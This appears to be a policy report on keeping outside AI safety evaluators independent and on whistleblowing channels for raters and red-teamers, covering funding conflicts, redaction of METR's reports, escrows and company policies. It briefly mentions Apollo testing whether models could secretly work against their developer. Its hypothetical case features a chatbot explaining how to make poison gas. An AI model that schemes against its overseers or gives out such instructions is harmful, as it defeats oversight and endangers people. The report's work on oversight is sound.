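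The direct payment is probably the smaller problem. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing that contract much more easily than a nonprofit with fifty staff. But the share would be far higher for Faculty alone, and Faculty's managers are the ones who would have to defend an unwelcome finding.

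The joint business group creates a different incentive. If Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, a report that Claude is unsafe could reduce Accenture's sales. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had a similar conflict when it audited the software company PeopleSoft while earning money from installing PeopleSoft's products for other customers. The two companies also promoted that business together. In 2004 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because of this arrangement, without needing to find that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong.

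In Accenture's favour, it has experience of how businesses use AI, and it can probably hire and train evaluators faster than a charity can. It also has a reputation to protect with many other clients. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will use other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That work would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it might give Accenture a commercial interest in the success of several developers instead of one.

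If the two companies want to keep both relationships, they could at least separate them. Faculty's evaluators could report to someone with no responsibility for the joint group and have bonuses that don't depend on its sales. The companies could also publish how much Accenture earns from Claude. The simplest solution would be to give the evaluation to a firm that doesn't sell anything alongside the model.

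METR refuses payment from AI companies and relies on donors. CNBC reports that donors had committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. This funding makes it easier for METR to turn down bad terms, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR uses the access developers give it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

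Donors can also create conflicts, because a donor who holds shares in a developer may gain from a favourable report, as the developer would. AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator funded by donations should publish the names of its main donors and their large holdings in AI companies, and avoid relying on any one donor.

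### Who controls what evaluators publish

An honest evaluation does the public little good if the developer can keep it private. In his September promise, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks, who spoke anonymously, told Reuters that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, though one of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

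The companies were worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets but could make a small evaluation organisation more dependent on a single client, which auditing's limits on fees are meant to prevent. A larger organisation could use separate teams for different developers.

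Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

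These replies are consistent with developers having a lot of control. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and the information most relevant to a model's risks is often confidential.

### The agreements since October

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, of which METR has the highest. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The terms that the companies and evaluators have published differ a good deal.

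| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
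| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns |

Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. There may be good reasons to start a new evaluator on a small task, but a trial period also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company that decides whether it passes. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by writing down in advance what an evaluator must do to pass, such as keeping data secure, and by letting its trust make the decision.

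At OpenAI, much of the criticism has been about whom evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

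Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports from Apollo's announcement. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it lets OpenAI decide whether some of the most useful evidence appears. Apollo's main protection is that it may report a refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

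Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If that is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay independent, which is to its credit. But the owners of an evaluator that a developer might buy could gain from the sale, and limits on fees don't address that conflict. An evaluator could promise not to sell itself to any developer for some years after assessing it. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and those disclosures should include a possible sale.

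### METR's November reports

METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic were an early test of what an evaluator with deep access can publish. The work began before Anthropic's embedded programme and was separate from it, but it raised the same issues. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

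METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR published its disagreement even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

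Anthropic could redact any evidence that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the researchers freely shared their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. They published a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss.

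Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious and may be correct, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would make the same one, and readers without the evidence cannot tell the difference.

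Developers don't always redact so heavily. When OpenAI reviewed an earlier report on its methods, METR (2025) made one material edit, removing a reference to a confidential draft, and kept its conclusions. The difference may reflect the subject, since the later report dealt with how Anthropic makes progress, which would be valuable information for its rivals.

METR's right to describe the redactions is valuable, but a developer should not be the only judge of what is confidential. A second evaluator or a government institute with the same access could read the full report and say publicly whether each redaction protects a real secret and whether the remaining text gives a fair picture. This second reader would have to come from outside the developer's usual group of evaluators, because otherwise it would depend on the developer for its next invitation.

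### Paying from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million based on 2025 figures. If six companies took part, the fund would have between $60 million and $300 million. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set the qualifications for evaluators. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period.

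The important part of this plan is that the fund chooses the evaluator as well as paying it. The Gujarat scheme assigned evaluators at random. That would be harder in AI because few organisations can do some of the work, such as testing a model's knowledge of virology. But the fund could list the organisations able to do each job and choose among them at random.

Rotation also has drawbacks, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems and few others can take over. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead audit partner to rotate but lets the firm stay, which seems a sensible model for a field this small.

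A voluntary fund would still depend on the companies as a group. A developer that disliked its evaluations could stop paying, and the fund's managers might choose gentler evaluators to avoid this. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could provide the initial funding, which would increase that risk. Fixing contributions for several years would help. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the American audit regulator, would help more but would require a law.

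### Laws and the White House accord

The White House accord is a one-page voluntary document and, as Reuters points out, does not specify how the independent reviews it calls for should work. A company could choose a business partner as its reviewer, pay it and keep the report private without clearly breaking its promise.

California has started to build a more formal system. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which CNBC describes as a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which it describes as a state registry of AI auditors. A verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps in the same direction, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would use such organisations nationally.

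Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, developed the idea and helped draft language for the federal bill. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has an interest in its own proposal, but the danger is real. Under a licensing system, the government could punish an evaluator that does this by revoking its licence.

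Licensing alone may not be enough, since Gujarat's pollution auditors filed false reports even though they risked losing their certification. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the two Californian bills. OpenAI has also backed the federal plan for verification organisations and prefers national requirements to state ones. A law can be strong even if the companies under review support it, but their support is a reason to check who picks the verifier, whether the verifier may sell the developer anything else, and who sees the report if the developer fails.

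## Designing a confidential channel for reviewers' concerns

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic because its terms allowed it to. Most individual reviewers have no such right. A rater who sees something wrong may have only her team lead to tell, so she needs another way to report concerns about the team lead.

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) is an international standard for handling reports of wrongdoing in four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, reviewed the standard in 2026 and left it in force. Its guidelines are meant for any organisation rather than for AI specifically, but its definitions suit AI review well. Whistleblowers include the staff of contractors and suppliers, and wrongdoing includes conflicts of interest and harm that has not happened yet.

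### One report from start to finish

A hypothetical supplier has 400 raters who judge conversations between users and a developer's chatbot. Three raters read each conversation, often at different times of day. One evening, a rater marks as unsafe a conversation in which the chatbot explains how to make a poisonous gas from household products. Later, her team lead tells all 12 raters on the shift to change their doubtful "unsafe" scores to "safe" because the week's figures look bad. She changes hers and decides that night to report him.

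The reviewer fills in a web form on her own phone, since the supplier may monitor her work computer. The form has space for what happened, when, how she knows, who else knows and whether anyone is in danger now. She gives the conversation's reference number instead of attaching a copy, so that she doesn't have to take a user's private chat, or instructions for making poison gas, out of the supplier's system.

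A reviewer who reports a concern should get an acknowledgement within two or three working days, with a case number and the date of the next message. Speeki, a company that sells assessments against the ISO 37002 standard, suggests three working days, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets a target of two. A reviewer who hears nothing may take the concern outside the organisation. In *ISO 37002*, an interview published by the reporting-software company GAN Integrity, Wim Vandekerckhove, an academic who helped write the standard, estimates that only about 8% of whistleblowers go straight outside their organisation. Others who go outside have already tried more than once to raise the concern internally, and often the organisation neglected them.

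Next, an intake officer checks whether the proposed case handler has a conflict of interest, such as a bonus that depends on the project or a past role in hiring the team lead. The rater should learn the handler's name before the handler sees her report, because she may know of an undeclared friendship. The supplier also has to decide in advance who receives reports about the intake officer. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, reports at Anthropic about the officer who normally receives them go to the company's president.

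The handler then assesses the report, a step ISO calls triage. The gas recipe should go to the developer's safety team the same day, without waiting for anyone to establish what the team lead did. An investigator should examine his instruction to change scores.

The handler also has to work out how likely retaliation is. Vandekerckhove suggests asking, for example, how big the rater's team is, whether she has raised the matter before and whether she expects trouble. If she objected in front of the whole shift, the team lead will probably guess who reported him. Keeping her name secret would then do little to protect her, and the supplier might do better to have someone else assign the whole team's work during the inquiry.

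A reviewer's dislike of the team lead is no reason to dismiss her report. Vandekerckhove says about half of all reports mix a personal grievance with a question of integrity, and he thinks organisations handle these mixed reports badly.

The investigator should save the score history and the team's messages before the team lead hears about the inquiry. The history shows that somebody changed the score at 9.40 pm, but not why. So the investigator looks at every score that raters on the project changed that month. If this team changed 60 scores from unsafe to safe and only 4 the other way, while other teams changed about as many in each direction, the investigator has evidence for the reviewer's account beyond her word. The team lead then gets a chance to answer, since he may have an innocent explanation, such as a new scoring rule that she had missed.

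Somebody outside the project decides the outcome. If the rater was right, other raters need to re-score the team's work, since disciplining the team lead leaves the false scores in place. The supplier must also tell the developer that the figures were wrong. It has an obvious reason not to, so its contract with the developer should require it.

The rater should hear what the investigator found and what the supplier changed, though not necessarily how it punished the team lead, who also has some right to privacy. If the supplier decides to do nothing, it should give her its reasons and the name of someone who can look at the case again.

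The last step is to check for retaliation. ISO's list of possible harms includes isolation, financial loss and poor performance ratings, and ISO also counts a failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm. In some types of case, OpenAI may contact the person who raised the concern 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. A freelancer may still be on the same project then and learn only later that she won't be hired for the next one, so a supplier should check again after about six months.

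Software could compare every rater's workload with that of similar raters each month, so that nobody has to look up the record of a rater who has reported a concern by name. If she went from 30 tasks a day to 12 while the others stayed near 30, her manager should have to explain why.

### Inquiry or technical decision?

Reviewers' concerns often need only a formal inquiry to establish what people did or a technical decision about what to do with a model or scoring guide, not both, at least at first.

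| Concern | Who handles it first | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model behaviour | The developer's safety team | A quick technical decision, plus an inquiry if someone hid the behaviour |
| Pressure to change a score | An investigator outside the project | A formal inquiry |
| Faulty instructions | The people who write the scoring guide | A technical decision, unless someone misled raters on purpose |
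| A colleague's undeclared interest | The team that screens reviewers | A quick check, then an inquiry if the omission looks deliberate |
| Harm to reviewers | Someone who can change their work that day | Immediate relief, then an inquiry if managers ignored warnings |

A concern sent to the wrong people may be handled too slowly or misunderstood. If the report about the gas recipe went to an inquiry, the inquiry might take weeks, and the chatbot could keep giving out the recipe in the meantime. If a report of the team lead's instruction went to the people who write the scoring guide, they might treat it as an ordinary disagreement about scoring.

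Similarly, OpenAI investigates misconduct, but for safety concerns it checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and it states that this is not a formal investigation. That is reasonable when experts honestly disagree, but well-informed people can still make a bad decision, especially if they want the launch to go ahead. The decision-makers should have to write down their reasons, and somebody with no stake in the launch should read them.

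Security flaws often have a separate technical reporting channel. OpenAI's *CVE Assignment Policy* covers flaws that could expose its systems or data, but not "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. A red-teamer may find a single prompt that both jailbreaks the model and reveals such a flaw. She should be able to report everything to one address and let the staff there sort it.

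### Confidential and anonymous reports

With a confidential report, the handler can phone the rater, judge how she knows what she claims and watch for retaliation, but the rater has to trust the handler. ISO's definition lets the handler share her name when someone needs to know it or the law requires it, so she should hear about those exceptions before she gives her name.

An anonymous report avoids this risk, but the handler can't protect someone whose name he doesn't know. If the report is an unsigned letter, he also can't ask the sender questions. Two-way anonymous messaging solves the second problem. When the rater submits her form, the software gives her a random case number and a password. The handler posts questions under that number, and she logs in to read and answer them. Neither side needs the other's email address.

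The website must also not keep technical records, such as internet addresses, that could identify the rater. OpenAI promises that it cannot see such data for anonymous reports on its Integrity Line. The rater has to return to the website to read messages, so the first screen should tell her when to check. If she loses the password, she will probably have to start again.

A supplier should accept both anonymous and named reports and let people start anonymously. A rater can give her name later if she comes to trust the handler, but she can't take it back. If she stays anonymous, she can still use the mailbox to report that she has stopped getting work, although the supplier can't confirm this without learning who she is.

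### Who should receive the reports

An office inside the company can act fastest, because it can open the score history and stop a team lead from giving further orders. But its staff work for the company that the report may embarrass. For a rater, that company could be the supplier or the developer. The supplier's staff can protect her hours but may fear losing the developer's business. The developer's staff may know little about her working conditions, though they can fix the model.

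An outside firm that runs the channel puts some distance between the rater and her managers. Many such firms only take messages and pass them back to the company, so she should find out who will investigate. Like evaluators, the firm also wants the company to renew its contract. Language also matters when raters work in many countries. Vandekerckhove describes German multinationals that wondered why their Latin American staff never contacted the company ombudsperson, who had a German name and spoke German.

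A board committee has power over executives, so it is the best internal recipient for a report that the head of safety hid a test result. But it may meet only a few times a year, and its members may own shares in the company. It would also be a poor place to send complaints about a scoring rule.

A public body can be the most independent recipient, and a regulator can demand documents and impose penalties. But it may have no authority if nobody has broken a law, and raters may fear that it will question their own conduct.

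No single recipient suits every report. According to Speeki, the standard recommends at least one channel outside the management hierarchy, and outside investigators where the organisation can't guarantee impartiality. A supplier could have an outside firm receive all reports and forward them by fixed rules, with any report about an executive going to the board. Reviewers should also be free to go straight to a public body, because the anti-corruption group Transparency International warns that people who distrust an internal system may otherwise stay silent.

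### How a report can identify its author

Removing the rater's name may not hide her identity. Her report cites the conversation about the gas, and the supplier's access log shows that only three raters opened that conversation. The shift record shows that only one of them was at work when the team lead gave his instruction. If he learns which conversation the report cites and can see both records, he can work out who reported him.

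Under ISO's definition of confidential reporting, the recipient must protect the author's name and any other information that could identify her. One way to do that is to ask about more conversations than the report mentions. Suppose the investigator asks the team lead about 200 conversations from the same month. If software assigns conversations at random, each rater has a 3 in 400 chance of having read any given one, and about a 78% chance of having read at least one of the 200. The team lead would then expect nine or ten of his 12 raters to have read something on the list. However, reading 200 conversations at six minutes each takes 20 hours, and more people see what users wrote.

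The handler could also leave out details and mention only "several unsafe answers this month". This takes no extra effort, but the team lead can't properly answer a vague accusation. Waiting a few weeks makes the timing less revealing, but the false scores stay in use. Neither is a good idea when people could get hurt.

Limiting who can search the logs also helps. If only two security staff can search them, and software records every search, a team lead can't quietly look up who opened a conversation. Other managers will then have to wait longer for answers to innocent questions, and the two security staff could still misuse their access. Another option is to check a random sample of changed scores every month. An inquiry that follows a report would then look much like a routine check. The monthly checks take staff time, but they would also catch changes that nobody reports.

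Sometimes a reviewer's identity can't be hidden. If a red team of four has one virologist, her colleagues will recognise a report about viruses as hers. The handler should tell her this before passing anything on, and let her choose between withdrawing the report and making it openly with protection. If the danger is serious enough that the handler would have to act even if she withdrew the report, she needs to know that before she submits it.

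### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has removed names from safety reports for decades. Flying magazine traces the system to an accident that revealed how little safety information the industry shared. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

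Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report hazards and their own mistakes to a reporting system run by NASA. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides funding, but NASA pays for the system's director to help keep it independent (NASA, 2016). Because NASA is a third party that doesn't regulate pilots (FAA Safety Briefing, 2010), a pilot can admit a mistake to people who can't take away her licence.

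A person reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) writes her name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. An analyst may phone her to clarify something. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to her as proof that she filed a report, and keeps no record of her identity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts combine several reports of the same event into one record and remove the names of people and companies. NASA promptly tells the FAA about urgent hazards, also without names. NASA (2017) counted more than 1.3 million reports since 1976.

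The FAA also offers limited immunity. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not penalise her if she meets certain conditions. Among the conditions NASA lists, the violation must be inadvertent and must not raise doubts about her competence or qualifications, and she must have had no other violation in the previous five years. According to *Flying*, she must also report within ten days. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them with the names still attached.

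A similar body for AI could take reports from raters and red-teamers at every supplier and publish the patterns it finds. A badly written scoring rule that hides dangerous answers at one supplier may also be in use at others. NASA's analysts have more than 175,000 hours of flying time between them, and the AI body would similarly need staff who understand how developers test models.

The immunity would have to work differently, because a rater has less to fear from a regulator than from her supplier. The supplier could promise not to punish raters who make an honest mistake, such as scoring 50 conversations under an out-of-date guide, and report it within ten days. The promise would not cover deliberately false scores. A rater who gave false scores because her team lead told her to falls between these cases, and the promise should cover her too, or people in her position will keep quiet.

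Removing names also protects fewer people in AI. Thousands of pilots may fly the same type of aircraft, but only six people might have tested an unreleased model. And once NASA returns the strip to the reporter, nobody there knows whom to protect or contact again. The design therefore works well for reports of faulty instructions and near misses, but poorly for complaints about a particular manager, which somebody has to investigate.

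### Information escrows

Some reviewers would speak up if they knew they were not alone. The first person to complain takes the biggest risk, so everyone may wait for somebody else. An information escrow holds a report, without acting on it, until a second person names the same problem, which means nobody has to be the only accuser. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), with sexual harassment as one of their examples.

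Callisto, an American nonprofit, applied the idea to sexual assault. In *Callisto* (2018), Rajan, Qin and colleagues describe a version in which even the people running the system can't read a report until it has a match:

- The user's own device encrypts her account and an identifier for the accused person, such as a link to a social media profile.
- Software uses the identifier to define a straight line. The calculation needs a secret held on separate servers, so a thief who steals the database can't simply try every name.
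- Each report includes one point on the line. The key that unlocks the reports is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis.
- Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one report doesn't reveal the key. A second report about the same person adds another point, and two points fix the line.
- A lawyer can then read the matched reports and contact each person separately to discuss what to do.

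For raters, the identifier could be a team lead's staff number or the number of a scoring rule. Broader problems are harder to match. For example, one rater might blame the team lead and another the project manager for the same instruction. Letting people choose several names or rules from a list would produce more matches, though some would be false.

Whether an escrow reveals more problems than an ordinary channel depends on how many people witness each problem. Suppose each witness independently has a 5% chance of using an ordinary channel and a 20% chance of using an escrow. With three witnesses, the chance of at least one ordinary report is about 14%, while the chance of the two reports that an escrow needs is only 10%. With five witnesses, the figures are 23% and 26%. With 20, they are 64% and 93%. The 5% and 20% are invented, but the example suggests that an escrow would suit a large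 pool of raters better than a small red team.

The form should send reports of dangerous model behaviour straight to the safety team instead of holding them in escrow, because only one person may have seen the behaviour and waiting for a matching report could let it harm someone. For other concerns, the rater could choose in advance whether the escrow deletes her report, keeps it or sends it on alone if nobody matches it within, say, six months.

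A team lead could also abuse the system by filing a false report about himself to find out whether anyone else has complained. The escrow should accept reports only from people who have worked on the project, and notify the lawyer of a match before it tells either reporter. Two matching reports don't prove an accusation, since friends can agree on a story. But each report has a date, and an account a rater wrote months before she heard of the other report is better evidence than one she wrote afterwards.

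### Writing the confidentiality agreement

A reviewer might not use any of these channels if she thinks it would break her contract. In August 2024, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), questioned OpenAI about reports that it had stopped workers from raising concerns about its technology. AIWI reports that after criticism that year, OpenAI and Anthropic removed clauses that barred departing staff from criticising the companies.

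Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. This does little for a rater, because the law rarely requires her to report anything. She needs a term that tells her what she may report, for example:

> You may report a suspected breach of the law, a serious safety risk, pressure to change a review, or harm to reviewers to anyone listed below, even if the information is confidential. You do not need our permission and do not have to tell us. This still applies after your contract ends and overrides anything else you have signed with us.

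The words "serious safety risk" matter because a dangerous answer from a chatbot may not break any law. American trade secrets law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report a suspected violation of the law. A red-teamer who relied on that protection would first have to decide whether a chatbot's recipe for a dangerous gas was illegal.

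The list below the term should give names and contact details, because a general reference to "the appropriate authorities" would leave a rater to guess which ones count. It could include the reporting offices at the supplier and the developer, the outside firm, public authorities and the reviewer's own lawyer. OpenAI names several American agencies and Congress, and tells staff they need not notify the company before contacting an outside authority.

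The agreement should also limit what a reviewer sends when she reports a concern. She should share only what the recipient needs, use reference numbers where she can, and send dangerous instructions only through a secure system. But she should not lose her protection over an honest mistake about how much to include, because she may be writing the report late at night and without legal advice.

A rater usually signs an agreement with the supplier, and the supplier signs another with the developer. Both agreements need to let the rater report problems. Otherwise the supplier could break its agreement with the developer by allowing her to make a report. The developer should also give up any right to demand the name of anyone who reports a problem.

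Developers may reasonably object that reports could reach rivals or journalists. Limiting reports to a list of recipients who must keep secrets addresses most of this concern, but a reviewer then has no one else to tell if everyone on the list ignores her. A compromise would let her state publicly that she reported a safety problem on a certain date and got no answer, without describing the problem. This would protect the developer's secrets and let others know to ask about the problem.

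Before using the agreement, the supplier could test it on ten raters, in their own languages, with a few invented cases. If several wrongly think it forbids them to report the gas recipe, the supplier should rewrite it.

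## Which reviewers are covered by company policies and by law

A reviewer whose confidentiality agreement has no clear term about reporting problems has to rely on the developer's own policy and on the law. How far these cover her depends on who employs her, what she wants to report and whom she tells. The table compares four kinds of reviewer. Its second column is about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the last applies to people whose work falls under the law of an EU country.

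| Reviewer | Developers' channels | California law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | She can use all of them | Protects her if she reports a suspected violation of the law. If her job involves catastrophic risk, it also protects reports of serious danger | Protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the AI Act |
| Contract reviewer employed by a supplier | OpenAI and Google include her, but OpenAI sends most misconduct reports to the supplier first | Probably protects her from the supplier if she reports a suspected violation | Protects her in the same way |
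| Outside evaluator | Anthropic seems to include evaluation organisations. OpenAI includes anyone who provides services to it | Probably protects her from her own employer, but not from the developer | Protects her in the same way, and her organisation too |
| Freelance red-teamer | OpenAI includes her. Anthropic and Google say that they protect contractors | Usually gives her nothing, because she is not an employee | Protects her in the same way |

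In the United States, reviewers have the least protection when their work is least secure. A freelance red-teamer can call a developer's hotline, but if the developer then stops hiring her, she usually has no claim under California's whistleblower laws. European law protects her much as it would an employee. Nearly all of these laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, which limits what any of these reviewers can safely report.

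### OpenAI's policy

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page one. The new policy applies to employees, agents, interns, the "extended workforce" (people who work for OpenAI but have another employer) and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". This clearly covers paid red-teamers and raters whom a supplier assigns to OpenAI's models. It is less clear whether it covers outside evaluators. METR, for example, took no payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and it was arguably scrutinising OpenAI rather than providing a service to it. OpenAI could settle the question by adding evaluators to the list.

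OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, and people can report it to a manager, the human resources, legal or compliance teams, or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, then checks that whoever takes the case has no conflict of interest. It promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

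OpenAI prefers people to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion at work first, but they can also go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The compliance team consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to tell the person when this informal review ends but does not say how long it might take. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the steps for misconduct.

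Whether a report is about misconduct or a safety concern can depend on intent. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and limiting dangerous abilities, as an example of a safety concern. A reviewer who finds that a team skipped a required test will rarely know whether the team did so on purpose. She would do best to report that the omission may have been deliberate and ask for an investigation, because an investigator gathers documents and interviews people.

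In a footnote, OpenAI adds a step for contract reviewers by asking members of its extended workforce to report concerns to their main employer first if the concerns "don't involve OpenAI employees and are not an emergency". The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate".

This rule would apply to the rater whose team lead told her to change "unsafe" scores to "safe". The team lead and the other raters on the shift work for the supplier, so OpenAI would send her there. A practical reason for this is that the supplier can question its own staff and change their shifts. But the false scores mislead OpenAI, and the supplier decides whether to tell OpenAI about them.

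The rater may be able to get around the footnote, because it is attached to the passage on misconduct. The chatbot's recipe for a poisonous gas is a safety concern, so she could report it directly to OpenAI and explain in the same report that somebody had altered the scores. But a rater shouldn't have to work this out from the position of a footnote. OpenAI could fix this by inviting direct reports about anything that makes a safety test less accurate.

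OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and says it may dismiss, or end the contracts of, people who retaliate. It is less clear what a reviewer could do if OpenAI broke this promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at any time.

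AIWI nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. It had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous version and found that the new one fully or partly met eight of them, though OpenAI said it had started the revision before receiving them. AIWI found that the policy still lacked, among other things, a right of appeal and a separate route for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI promises to get people's consent before sharing their identity outside an authorised group, but this promise appears only in the appendix for the EU.

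### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

OpenAI published its first version of the policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. It had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. When this became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would drop the terms. In June, a group of current and former AI company staff called for a "right to warn" the public about risks.

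According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a second dispute followed in July, when insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports.

Exit agreements affect the review of AI systems because former employees often become outside evaluators. An evaluator who has promised never to criticise a developer can hardly publish a critical report on its model. If the developer can also take back her shares, she has a financial reason to keep quiet, and she may not be allowed to disclose it on a conflict-of-interest form.

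OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public statements but did not apply to internal reports or reports to regulators. It said it now used non-disparagement terms only when both sides agreed not to criticise each other. Screeners should ask former employees about non-disparagement agreements, including mutual ones, before letting them review their old employer's models.

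### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published its first whistleblowing policy around the end of 2025 and had updated it by March 2026. It covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests its models and what safeguards they need. In its first reading, AIWI pointed out that Anthropic does not present it as a complete whistleblowing policy. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published.

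A contract reviewer could therefore find it hard to tell whether her concern belongs there. A report that a team lead tampered with scores from a test required by the Responsible Scaling Policy does belong there, but a report that he tampered with scores on the chatbot's politeness probably doesn't. Raters often don't know what their scores are for, so Anthropic should accept reports from people who are unsure.

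The policy is mainly for employees and directors, but AIWI thought research partners and evaluation organisations could apparently use the channel too. People can report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Anthropic also said in its 2025 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute that it protects contractors, research partners and suppliers with access to its systems, and places no special limits on contractors. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two further channels for employees, one for urgent incidents of harmful use and one for suggesting safety improvements.

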